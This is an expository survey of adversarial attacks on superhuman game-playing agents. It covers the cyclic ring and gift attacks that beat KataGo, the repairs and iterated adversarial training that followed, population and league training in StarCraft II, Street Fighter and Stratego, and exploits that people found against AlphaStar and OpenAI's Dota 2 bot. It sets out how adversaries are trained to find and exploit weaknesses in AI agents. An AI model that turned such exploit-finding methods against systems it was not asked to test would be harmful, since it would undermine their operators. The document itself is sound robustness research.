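They also measured how well each network predicted who would end up owning the ring, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed network. A network that always answered 0, meaning undecided, would have an error of 1. So the convolutional network was confidently wrong about most rings. The mixed network judged some rings correctly, but on average it did no better than always answering 0.

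The same experiment shows that a network can acquire the weakness without self-play. But human games also contain few large rings, so the result is consistent with a lack of relevant experience. Wu's early results with KataGo also suggest this explanation. He started a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions with rings, and within two months many of its evaluations had changed dramatically.

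Extra examples have not fully removed the problem, which is the main evidence for the third explanation. Tseng and colleagues found that networks trained against one kind of ring could still lose to another, even when the two looked much alike to people and called for nearly the same defence. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to misjudge. He expects some failures to remain because so many features can vary at once, including the size of the eyes, the number of shared liberties, ko fights and the number of groups involved. Someone who favours the second explanation could answer that KataGo needs to train on still more rings. It would count heavily against the third explanation if a network trained on a limited set of rings could reliably handle new kinds, but nobody has produced such a network.

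The causes can also reinforce each other. Another participant in the discussion with Wu imagined a network that cannot recognise rings in general. It might learn to avoid them in one corner, then lose to them in another, and forget the first lesson while learning the second. On present evidence, scarce examples probably explain why the mistake arose, and poor generalisation explains why it is hard to remove. Convolutions seem to make the problem worse. KataGo now has a transformer-based network, according to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, so researchers can test the role of architecture again on a much stronger program.

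### Other structures that networks misread

Networks also make such errors with common patterns. A *ladder* is a chase in which one player keeps putting a group in atari as it zigzags across the board. Beginners learn to read ladders early, and Ju and colleagues collected 1.655 million examples from their human games. Yet when they trained a small add-on to read the outcome of a ladder from each finished network, it was right only 59% of the time with the convolutional network and 80% with the mixed one. The difficulty seems to be distance, since the result can depend on a stone on the far side of the board. KataGo avoids much of the problem because its network is given the results of a conventional calculation of which stones a ladder can capture. In *A new run of KataGo released*, lightvector explains that the network only has to learn how to use this information.

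Other weaknesses have needed their own fixes. Wang's team notes that many programs misplayed a complicated opening sequence called Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger until developers added countermeasures. Modern programs also all failed on a famous Go problem. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how Wu responded by training KataGo on that one problem for a week with 28 graphics processors.

In each of these cases, people already knew which structure to work on. The remaining danger comes from structures nobody has thought to check, especially those where a rule that is nearly always right fails. Like large rings, they would be exploitable if the program did not avoid them and the loss lay too far ahead for its search to find.

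## Attempts to repair Go programs

Large rings are a favourable test of whether developers can repair a known weakness, because people can describe the failure precisely and produce as many examples as they like. KataGo's creator, David Wu, began the first repair in December 2022, after Wang and colleagues had found the cyclic attack. According to Tseng and colleagues, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then started from hand-written positions based on the adversary's strategy. Wu added more positions as players on Go servers found other rings that KataGo misjudged, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. That is still small compared with the roughly 14% of self-play games that KataGo starts from unusual positions of any kind.

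The repaired networks defended well against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then resumed the adversary's training against KataGo's May 2023 network, which had trained on rings for five months. The retrained adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, while the original had won 97% against the unrepaired network. The extra training took about 1,150 GPU-days, less than 5% of the 25,888 that Tseng and colleagues estimate it took to train the May 2023 network.

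### Defining a robust Go program

Tseng and colleagues then tested this repair and two others for human robustness, training-compute robustness and inference-compute robustness. Their definitions of these terms are more precise than the outline given earlier.

In the definition of human robustness, an imaginary observer who knows how the game will go picks the moment when a person of ordinary skill takes over from the program. The person doesn't have the observer's hindsight, and it would be unrealistic to expect them to pick the moment by foreseeing the program's mistakes. A rescue counts only if the person finds the better moves on purpose. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which might block an attack by accident, but they lose this protection once they learn that the captures are unnecessary.

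The *p*-level training-compute robustness of a program is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins at least a fraction 1 − *p* of its games against the program, using no more computation per move than the program does. Dividing this by the computation used to train the program gives a relative figure. The definition assumes that attackers cannot copy the network. KataGo's networks are public, so its figure indicates how hard it is to find a weakness in KataGo rather than how hard it is to match KataGo's strength.

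Any program does better against a fixed opponent when it searches more, so Tseng and colleagues test inference-compute robustness by comparing each adversary with a baseline, a copy of the victim limited to 512 visits. The victim lacks this robustness if it needs more search to overcome the adversary than to overcome the copy.

### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo's strongest network of December 2023 had trained on rings for a year. Tseng and colleagues tested it for other weaknesses by taking an early version of the original adversary, from before it discovered rings, and training it against this network for about 1,700 GPU-days. The adversary won 91% of games with the network playing at 512 visits, and they estimate that the network is superhuman from 64 visits. In total, training the adversary took about 6% of the compute used to train the network.

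The adversary wins through what the team calls the *gift attack*:

1. The adversary places a group inside KataGo's territory. The group is dead if KataGo plays correctly.
2. KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, for no good reason, and lets the adversary capture both.
3. The adversary captures them with a single stone, which KataGo would like to take back.
4. Taking it back would repeat an earlier board position, so the superko rule forbids it. The adversary uses the delay to make a second eye, and its dead group comes back to life.

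The input to KataGo's network marks every move that superko forbids, and the gift would not help KataGo even without that rule. In one game described on FAR.AI's page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It revived one group with a gift at move 344 and another group with a second gift at move 366, which cost it the game. After the team reported the attack, Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions.

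The gift attack becomes much less effective when KataGo searches more. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert who had copied the original cyclic attack, also copied this one but won only when KataGo had a single visit. His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the gift.

Rings remained a more serious problem. Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had won 47% of games against the May 2023 network and trained it for another 1,098 GPU-days against successive KataGo releases. The adversary then won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. It built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, perhaps because KataGo's training had left fewer shapes that still worked. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat the network this way at 512 visits.

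In February 2024, Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the ring attack's win rate against KataGo at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 test games against KataGo at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 adversary further, against the May 2024 network. After only 293 GPU-days, it won 75% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536 by building a larger, more elongated ring. The adversary used its usual 600 visits, so at the higher setting KataGo searched more than 100 times as many positions per move.

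Pelrine copied this attack too, beating the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. His wins show that an expert can still beat the repaired KataGo with ring attacks without a computer's help, but not that an ordinary amateur can.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's method depends on people to supply the positions. Tseng and colleagues also tried *iterated adversarial training*, which automates the process. They started with the unrepaired KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the network played 18% of its training games against a frozen adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved network.

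In each round, the network soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on, although it rarely reached 100%. With 16 visits or more, it generally also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, while training the nine adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much.

The ninth adversary, which the network had never trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Training it took 26% as much compute as training the network, if the network's total includes the compute used to train the adversaries from the first eight rounds.

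To represent an attacker who had not taken part in this process, Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary from the same early version they had used for the gift attack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits, and training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the network. Even without search, it won 13%. It also used a ring, but this ring included *bamboo joints*, pairs of stones that normally cannot be separated because the defender can answer a cut on one side by connecting on the other. At the end, the adversary threatened one of these joints. The network made the usual connection, which filled one of the ring's last two liberties, and the adversary then captured the whole ring.

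The same adversary won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. Another new adversary, which began games by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. Iterated training seems to have made it harder to find attacks that work against a deep search. But adversaries improve unpredictably. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visits, so more training might have made the new attacks work there too. The ninth adversary's wins show that exploitable positions still existed at that depth.

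The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly once the network had 16 visits or more, probably because they had settled on poor strategies during training. The networks from those rounds were still vulnerable, since the ninth adversary later beat all of them, even at high visits.

This defence may have reduced ordinary playing strength. At 4,096 visits, the unrepaired network won 66% of games against the final defended one, a gap of about 115 Elo points. Tseng and colleagues also switched off several of KataGo's usual training features to simplify the experiment, which may explain part of the gap. Developers who want the strongest possible program would still have a reason to train on fewer adversarial games.

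### Changing the network

The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Tseng and colleagues trained it from scratch on self-play games for 563 GPU-days. They estimate it reaches the level of the best humans at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals. FAR.AI's page *Vision transformer* describes it as "just shy of superhuman" at that number of visits.

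The original adversary won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits without retraining. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. A small convolutional network that the team trained for comparison was also highly vulnerable to the retrained adversary, so the attack did not depend on a weakness specific to transformers. The transformer became vulnerable early in training and grew more vulnerable as its play improved.

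This result is better evidence about what causes the weakness than about how little compute attackers need to exploit it. The retraining alone took 73% as much compute as training the transformer, and training the original adversary had already taken almost four times as much as training the transformer. Tseng and colleagues also do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would judge rings correctly.

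Ju and colleagues report a more encouraging result for *ResTNet*, the mixed network described in the previous section. Its version for the full-size board has ten blocks, starting with one convolutional block followed by three groups, each with two convolutional blocks and one transformer block. This network reduced the cyclic adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. It also played better overall, winning 60.9% of games against four small KataGo networks, compared with 53.6% for the purely convolutional version.

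However, the adversary in this test had trained against KataGo, and Ju and colleagues did not retrain it against ResTNet. A lower success rate may mean that ResTNet handles rings better, that the old attack is poorly matched to it, or both. KataGo's repaired network of December 2023 had looked much safer than ResTNet, since the original adversary never beat it, but a retrained version won 65% of games.

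The test also began with a ring already on the board. This is a good way to measure whether a network can handle a known type of position, but it gives the adversary no chance to steer the game toward rings that ResTNet evaluates less accurately. And because the test used only 24 starting positions, its results may not hold for other rings.

### How far the defences raised the cost of attack

The table compares the main attacks in GPU-days. Each attack's cost includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from.

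| Program | Attack | Adversary's win rate | Cost of attack | Share of the program's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo before repair | Original ring attack | 97% at 4,096 visits | 2,223 | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 47% at 4,096 | 3,378 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% at 512 | 1,865 | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring with a fixed inner shape | 65% at 4,096; 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 | 13% |
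| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096; 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary | 59% at 4,096; 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring with bamboo joints | 81% at 512; 4% at 4,096 | 1,401 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% at 65,536 | 2,632 | 467% |

(The original attack's share is 10% here instead of the 14% that Wang and colleagues gave, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

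KataGo's own repair shows no clear trend towards attacks that need a larger share of the network's training compute. The estimated compute used to train the network nearly doubled between the unrepaired version and the May 2024 version, and the attacks still needed about a tenth as much. An attacker who already had the 2023 adversary needed only 293 more GPU-days to beat the newer network, less than 1% of the compute used to train it. This supports the view that the gap between capability and robustness is a lasting property of such systems.

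These figures are also upper limits, because the researchers wasted some of their computing, and a more experienced attacker could probably do the same work with less. At one stage, 59% of the gift adversary's training games ran to the move limit, until the team penalized this outcome more than an ordinary loss. In the fourth round of iterated training, a poor choice of practice opponents may have wasted 420 GPU-days.

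Other results fit the passing-stage view. The repaired programs lost less often than the original, and some attacks that worked at 512 visits almost stopped working at 4,096. The defence that used the most compute also took the most compute to attack, if we leave out the undertrained transformer. But Tseng and colleagues found that every defended program needed more search to beat its strongest adversary than to beat the 512-visit copy of itself. None of the programs was human-robust either, since an amateur could stop the ring attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

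Defending against a known attack takes little compute. KataGo's total training compute rose by roughly 18,000 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024, and a few tenths of a percent of that is less than 100 GPU-days. A maintainer who hears about each attack could therefore keep patching the program. But an attacker has no reason to announce an exploit, so the defender must also spend compute searching for it. This is why Tseng and colleagues want faster ways to train varied adversaries, and networks that learn more from each one. They also suggest training against a population of opponents, and updating a program while an attacker is still studying it, so that the attacker loses the advantage of facing a fixed program.

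Training on more ring positions may not be enough by itself to fix the weakness. Iterated training used attack games at more than 200 times the initial rate of KataGo's repair, yet the program still misjudged new rings. It trained on many games but only a few styles of attack, because each round used a single adversary. No one has tested training a program on a very large variety of rings.

These rings may not be separate weaknesses. In an edited conversation from the All Things Go podcast, published by Go Magic, Wu describes them as corner cases of a single problem, too numerous for the training data to cover completely. Tseng and colleagues similarly note that a person who can beat one ring attack can almost certainly beat them all. If all rings count as one weakness, the team's attacks on the repaired programs uncovered only one new kind at superhuman settings, the gift attack. There may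 therefore be few distinct flaws, which favours the passing-stage view. But the same evidence shows that the networks have not learned the general idea that would let them handle all rings, even after many examples.

### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has since become considerably stronger. The update log of its public training run lists a "very strong large model" on 8 April 2026, trained by a contributor and the company ZhiziGo. It was still the highest-rated network in a July copy of the log. KataGo's first official version with support for transformer networks came out on 29 July. According to the log, these networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. The main training run received its first transformers on 25 August. In September, the developers reported that training problems were probably still holding the transformers back. By mid-November, one of them had the highest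 reliable rating.

These ratings come from games between KataGo networks, so they measure only ordinary strength. The log mentions no tests against adaptive attacks.

In the podcast conversation that Go Magic published, Wu says the problem is "still unsolved" as a matter of fundamental research, because nobody knows how to make a network reliably robust to such positions. The published version is undated and may predate the transformers. Those networks could be more robust, given ResTNet's results, but the defeat of the earlier vision transformer is a reason for caution.

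The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. KataGo began releasing a larger and stronger design that month, but they left it out because using it would have meant adapting their software. Their attacks therefore do not show whether the 2026 networks are vulnerable. The best test would be to retrain an adversary against one of the transformers and then play the two against each other at high visits, as they did with the older networks.

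## Training against many opponents instead of oneself

In self-play, a program practises only against copies of itself, which share its blind spots. Several training methods instead use a collection of opponents, some of which train only to beat the main program. If self-play makes programs like KataGo exploitable, these methods should produce agents that can resist new attackers.

### Policy-space response oracles

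Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which builds a set of strategies one at a time. A *policy* here is the strategy that a trained network plays, and an *oracle* is any procedure that looks for a best response. The method works as follows:

1. Give each player one starting policy, such as random play.
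2. Play the policies against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Treat the table as a small game in which a player's only decision is which policy to use. Solve this game for a mixture of policies, for example its Nash equilibrium.
4. Freeze the mixture, and use reinforcement learning to train a new policy against opponents drawn from it.
5. Add the new policy to the set, fill in the missing results, and return to step 3.

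In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the set starts with only rock. In the first round, the mixture is all rock, and the best response is paper. In the second round, the table covers rock and paper. Paper beats rock and ties with itself, so the equilibrium of this small game is all paper, and the best response is scissors. The set now contains all three throws, and solving the table gives each a probability of one third. Nothing beats that mixture, so the process stops. Simple self-play would instead return to rock and keep cycling.

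If every best response is exact and step 3 finds an equilibrium, PSRO always reaches an equilibrium of a finite two-player zero-sum game. As Lanctot and colleagues point out, it may first have to list every strategy, as in rock-paper-scissors. Listing every strategy would be impossible in Go. The guarantee fails if reinforcement learning doesn't find a best response, because PSRO can then stop while an exploit remains.

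A policy trained only against an equilibrium mixture also gets no practice in situations that the mixture never reaches. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy in the set a minimum chance of selection. They also showed, in a laser-tag game, that agents can overfit badly to their training partners. Agents that had learned together scored 34% to 72% less, depending on the map, when paired with agents from another run that differed only in its random seed. With a parallel version of PSRO, the drop was 5.5% to 15%.

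In Leduc hold'em, a poker game with a six-card deck, PSRO reduced exploitability faster at first, but a neural-network version of fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that fictitious self-play learned a more accurate average at decisions late in a hand, whereas PSRO only mixes complete policies. PSRO won more against a set of fixed opponents, so again the more exploitable method did better against ordinary opponents.

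### AlphaStar's league

In 2019, DeepMind used a much larger population to train AlphaStar to play StarCraft II. Players of this video game gather resources, build armies and fight in real time while seeing only part of the map. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe a *league* of agents that all began by imitating human games. DeepMind periodically saved a frozen copy of each agent as another opponent.

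*Main agents* are the agents DeepMind intended to use. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against frozen players from the whole league. The remaining 15% were against earlier main agents that they could no longer beat and against past exploiters.

*Main exploiters* were trained to beat the current main agents. An exploiter that was winning less than 20% of its games spent some of its time playing earlier, easier versions of the main agents. Once it had beaten all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had reached its time limit, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its starting point so that it would learn to exploit a different weakness.

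*League exploiters* looked for strategies that beat every frozen player in the league. Each one had a 25% chance of being reset whenever the league saved a copy of it.

The league chose most frozen opponents by how much trouble they caused. If an agent beats a given opponent with probability *x*, that opponent gets a weight of

(1 − *x*)<sup>*p*</sup>

where a larger *p* concentrates training on the hardest opponents. Suppose *p* is 2 and an agent beats three opponents 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so the agent plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. A rare strategy that beats the agent therefore gets a lot of attention, whereas in a uniform mixture of hundreds of opponents it would hardly affect training.

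The full league had three main agents and nine agents that were there to find weaknesses (three main exploiters and six league exploiters). Training lasted 44 days, used 32 of Google's specialised AI chips for each agent, and produced almost 900 frozen players.

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this design in a smaller setting with one map and one of the game's three races. The first comparison used main agents only. The last column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

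| Opponents in training | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current agent only (self-play) | 1519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1143 | 69% |
| Past versions, weighted by difficulty | 1273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half weighted past versions | 1540 | 71% |

The self-play agent and the agent trained on the half-and-half mixture differ by only 21 Elo points, but their worst results differ by 25 percentage points. It would be hard to tell from an Elo rating that the self-play agent had forgotten how to beat some of its predecessors.

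Adding exploiters further improved both ordinary strength and robustness in this experiment. The main agents' Elo rating rose from 1540 to 1693 with main exploiters, and to 1824 with league exploiters as well. A measure of how well the best mixture of a league's agents does against other leagues rose from 6% to 35% and then to 62%.

However, the opponents in these tests came from the same kinds of training. The second measure also applies to a mixture of the whole league, while the agent that plays is a single network. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's online games against people "do not directly measure" how exploitable it is under repeated play.

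Among the league's agents for one race, Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. Without the exploiters, the game would have looked almost transitive. This fits with a reply available to defenders of the spinning-top hypothesis, that strategies like the one KataGo's adversary uses lie outside the usual population.

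### New attackers against population-trained agents

A stricter test is to freeze the finished agent and train a new attacker against it. Czempin and Gleave (2022) used this test in two small games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*. They trained a main agent against *n* opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, alternating between training the opponents and the main agent. Each opponent trained for as many steps as the main agent, so the defence took *n* + 1 times as much computation as self-play.

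In a zero-sum version of laser tag, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to outperform agents that had trained by self-play for 25 million. Against agents trained with 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as many. But the defence had used 81 times as much computation. Measured in steps, the attack had fallen from about 60% of the cost of training to less than

(2 × 15 million) / (81 × 25 million) ≈ 1.5%

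The defended agents were harder to attack than the self-play agents, but far easier relative to the amount of training they had received. Attackers that kept training eventually beat them on average. Against self-play agents, the average attacker got worse after about 20 million steps, which Czempin and Gleave attribute to unstable training. The self-play agents varied a lot, and some were robust without any defence.

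The results were more encouraging in the other game, Simple Push. One player knows which of two landmarks is the target, and the other has to work it out from the first player's movements. The original game was so simple that the attack failed, and it succeeded only after Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other one of 50 signals that had no effect on the game. The best policy ignores these signals, but self-play had not taught the agents to do so reliably. Training against just two opponents made the agents much more robust, and using more, up to 16, gave no clear further benefit. Attackers then had to train for at least as many steps as the victim to gain any advantage, and even twice as many steps gave them only a small one.

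Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed may depend on how many broad strategies a game offers rather than how many positions it has. If so, Go's enormous number of positions would not by itself make the defence impractical. The ring attacks are a reason for doubt, because they all follow one broad plan, yet KataGo had to learn about them one shape at a time.

In *FightLadder*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on the fighting game Street Fighter II, and the 2026 thesis *Reinforcement Learning* reprints it. They compared league training, PSRO, fictitious self-play and two methods in which a pair of agents learn against each other. They then trained a new exploiter against the highest-rated agent from each method. The starting agent had trained only against the game's built-in opponent. Each cell gives the results for an agent playing on the left and on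 the right of the screen.

| Method | Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| League training | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| PSRO | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| Independent learning | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Independent learning at two speeds | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Starting agent | – | 99% / 99% |

Most of the methods reduced the exploiter's win rate, but not by much. On the left side, the league agent was rated 600 points above the agent from independent learning, but the exploiter's win rate against it was only 2 percentage points lower. The league also used about 14 times as many training steps.

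None of these agents was superhuman, and most were weaker than the game's built-in opponent, which was rated 1395 on the left and 1541 on the right. Their weaknesses may come from poor play in general. The league was also much smaller than AlphaStar's. The results do show that adding exploiters to training does not guarantee protection against an exploiter trained later. In these experiments, attackers needed somewhat more training to beat agents trained against a population, but with enough training they still won.

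### Regularised self-play in Stratego

DeepNash, which DeepMind published in 2022, keeps self-play but changes the rewards to stop the players from going round in circles. It plays Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. DeepNash's method, *regularised Nash dynamics*, compares each player with a reference strategy. When a player takes action *a*, its reward changes by

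−η × ln(π(*a*) / ρ(*a*))

where π(*a*) is the probability that the player gives to the action, ρ(*a*) is the probability in the reference strategy, and η sets the strength of the effect. The opponent's reward changes by the opposite amount, so the game remains zero-sum.

In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the reference might throw each option a third of the time. With η = 0.2, a player who throws rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each loses 0.2 × ln(0.6 / 0.333), or about 0.12, whenever it throws rock, and gains about 0.10 whenever it throws paper or scissors. This pull towards the reference dampens the cycle until both players settle. They generally settle somewhere other than the equilibrium of the original game, so the method makes the settled strategy the new reference and repeats the process. In the method's exact form, the sequence of settled strategies approaches an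 equilibrium. DeepNash approximates the method with a neural network, so it has no such guarantee.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, who developed a rival program, argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) that DeepNash was not superhuman. It won 42 of its 50 counted games on the website Gravon, but most strong players had left the site by then. Its opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness and reuse it. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

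Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, also learns by self-play, with training that pushes it towards more random play. This push is strong early in training, when the network changes quickly, and weakens as the changes get smaller. They found that weakening it too fast brought quick gains but left the program too predictable, which often made it easy to exploit. A second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and Ataraxos uses these predictions to search ahead before each move. Training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

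Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the most decorated player in the game's history. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The match gave Niemeijer a real chance to find exploits because he knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to prepare between games, and earned an extra $100 for each win. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

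Niemeijer had even more practice at Barrage, a version of Stratego with eight pieces a side. He first played 50 games against Ataraxos without search, winning 21 and losing 26. He then played 50 against the version with search, which used the same method to arrange its pieces, and won only 14 and lost 31.

These matches are good evidence that Ataraxos is superhuman and that an expert cannot quickly find a way to beat it. They are weaker evidence that it is robust against an adversary trained to beat it, since years of professional use did not expose KataGo's weaknesses. The other Stratego programs that Sokota and colleagues tested were too weak to test its robustness, as Ataraxos won at least 97 of 100 games against each.

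Ataraxos searches for moves by using its own network to simulate both players. A penalty normally keeps the chosen move close to what the network would play without search. When Sokota and colleagues removed this penalty, the program's rating fell from 2218 to 1733, far below the 2095 it achieved without any search. Without the penalty, the search exploited quirks in its own network that other opponents did not share.

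*Beyond Reasoning* provides a small test of regularised Nash dynamics, DeepNash's method, against trained attackers. Solly, the Liar's Poker agent, learned by this method, and its attackers won less as its training went on. They still made a profit at the end, but the game had three players and so lacked the guarantees that hold for two.

### Adversaries for cooperative games and football

Training against an adversary is harder when the players are supposed to cooperate. An adversary trained to lower the score of its partner, the victim, can do so by not helping, which teaches the victim nothing. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, require the adversary to play a strategy that would be the best choice with at least one possible partner. To enforce this, each adversary trains only to score well alongside a second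 agent, the *manipulator*. The manipulator acts so that the adversary learns habits that expose the victim's weaknesses.

In a small example, one of the adversary's options makes the victim lose a point whatever the victim does. An ordinary adversary always picks it. The new rule forbids that option, and the victim learns to choose between its own two options with equal probability, which guarantees it an average of 0.5 with any rational partner. In two-player zero-sum games, however, an adversary that minimises the victim's score is already maximising its own. Lauffer and colleagues note that their adversarial training is then identical to the ordinary kind, so rational policy gradient offers no new defence for Go.

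*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes MADRID, a method that searches for weaknesses in TiZero, a strong program for simulated football, without training an adversary. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 areas according to where the ball is, and stores a situation for each pairing of an area with one of several reference programs. It repeatedly alters a stored situation, for example by moving players, and measures how much better the reference program does there than TiZero. The new situation replaces the one already on record if the gap is larger.

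MADRID finds varied failures, including situations in which TiZero mishandles the offside rule. Trained adversaries tend to settle on a single exploit, so this kind of search could help developers of other programs find weaknesses they had not thought of. But MADRID can place the players and the ball anywhere, so the failures it finds are exploitable only if a real opponent can bring about those situations. TiZero's strength relative to other programs also does not show that it is superhuman.

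### The cost of a league for Go

None of these studies trained a Go program. The closest experiment with a full-strength Go program is the iterated adversarial training of KataGo, which resembles a league with one main agent and one main exploiter. It did not test whether a large, varied population would work better.

Such a test would take a lot of computation. Each adversary in that experiment took about 570 GPU-days to train. At that rate, 80 adversaries would take around 45,000 GPU-days, somewhat more than the roughly 40,000 used to train KataGo's May 2024 network. Developers could save computation by starting new adversaries from old ones, but the new ones would probably resemble each other and find similar attacks.

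The exploiters would also need a lot of training time, because the original cyclic adversary made slow progress at first. A league that reset its exploiters too early would miss such attacks, and the main agent would look robust only because the exploiters had not trained for long enough.

A population could also help during play. Suppose a developer had ten Go programs, each with a different weakness, and chose one at random for each game. An attack that worked on only one would win about a tenth of the time, unless the opponent could recognise the program from its moves and switch attacks. But the known Go programs all misjudge rings, so mixing them would offer little protection.

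## What human opponents found in StarCraft, Dota 2 and Go

Human opponents usually get only a few games against a program, while a trained adversary can play a frozen agent hundreds of thousands of times. But humans can reason about the program's mistakes and try a new idea in the next game. Professionals and members of the public have played well-known programs in StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Go, and several found ways to win.

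### AlphaStar against professionals

In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had won all ten of its games against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. StarCraft II has three races with different units, and both men had to play Protoss. TLO normally played Zerg, so MaNa's 5–0 defeat is the better evidence of AlphaStar's strength.

The conditions favoured the program. A human player has to move a camera to see different parts of the map, while this version of AlphaStar could observe all the visible areas at once. It averaged fewer actions per minute than either professional, but its bursts during battles were extremely fast and accurate. DeepMind also used a different agent in each game, so a weakness a player noticed in one opponent might be absent from the next.

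MaNa then won a live game against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera. He used a flying transport to drop two powerful ground units at the edge of AlphaStar's base. AlphaStar turned its whole army around to defend, and MaNa lifted his units out before it arrived. He repeated this several times, and AlphaStar responded the same way each time. Its army spent much of the game walking back and forth while MaNa built the force that beat it. A good human player would probably have left a few units at home or built aircraft to shoot down the transport.

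MaNa's win was a single game against an agent that had trained for only about a week, so it gives no reliable estimate of how often the method would work. Such harassment is also a normal tactic between human players. AlphaStar's failure to adjust was striking, but the win does not show that a weak player could have beaten it.

DeepMind's later version of AlphaStar, trained in a league, played anonymously on the European server. After 30 further games with each race, its final ratings were 6275 for Protoss, 6048 for Terran and 5835 for Zerg. All three were in the Grandmaster league and above 99.8% of ranked players. On a server with 90,000 ranked players, the remaining 0.2% would be 180 people, including the world's best professionals. The ratings show that AlphaStar was very strong, but not that it was superhuman.

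### The one-on-one Dota 2 bot

Dota 2 is normally a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one "hero", and each team tries to destroy the other's base. OpenAI's first Dota program, from 2017, played a much smaller one-on-one version. Both sides used the same hero, and a player won by killing the opponent twice or destroying a defensive tower. Groups of computer-controlled soldiers, called *creeps*, marched towards each other and attacked whatever they met.

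The bot learned mainly by self-play. OpenAI's blog post *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that in the week of that year's world championship, the bot beat the professional Arteezy 10–0 and SumaiL, a leading one-on-one player, 6–0. It then beat the former world champion Danil "Dendi" Ishutin on stage. The matches were short, but they are good evidence that the bot was superhuman under its narrow rules.

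OpenAI also let people at the championship play the bot and offered prizes for beating it. They soon found three methods that worked:

1. A player attracts the enemy creeps just after they appear and leads them around the map. Eventually, several dozen are following the player, and the player's own creeps wear down the bot's undefended tower.
2. A player buys two cheap items that make the hero faster than the bot's, then chases the bot down for an early kill.
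3. A player lands several of the hero's area attacks in quick succession at the very start of the game.

The third method took considerable skill, and the second is a fairly ordinary plan that the bot handled badly. The first method resembles the attacks on KataGo. It hardly involves fighting the bot, and a player who could never beat SumaiL in a normal duel could use it. Self-play would seldom produce this situation, because neither copy of the bot had a reason to start collecting creeps. Nobody systematically tested the method against ordinary human players, but a competent person would probably notice the creeps leaving and defend the tower.

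Earlier that week, the professional player Pajkatt had beaten the bot in a game with an unusual item choice. OpenAI included the item in further training, and the bot went on to beat stronger players. OpenAI expected that it could fix the three new exploits in much the same way, which fits the view that such exploits are a passing stage. But it moved on to the five-player game, so nobody found out whether the public would have kept finding new exploits after each fix.

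### OpenAI Five and its 42 defeats

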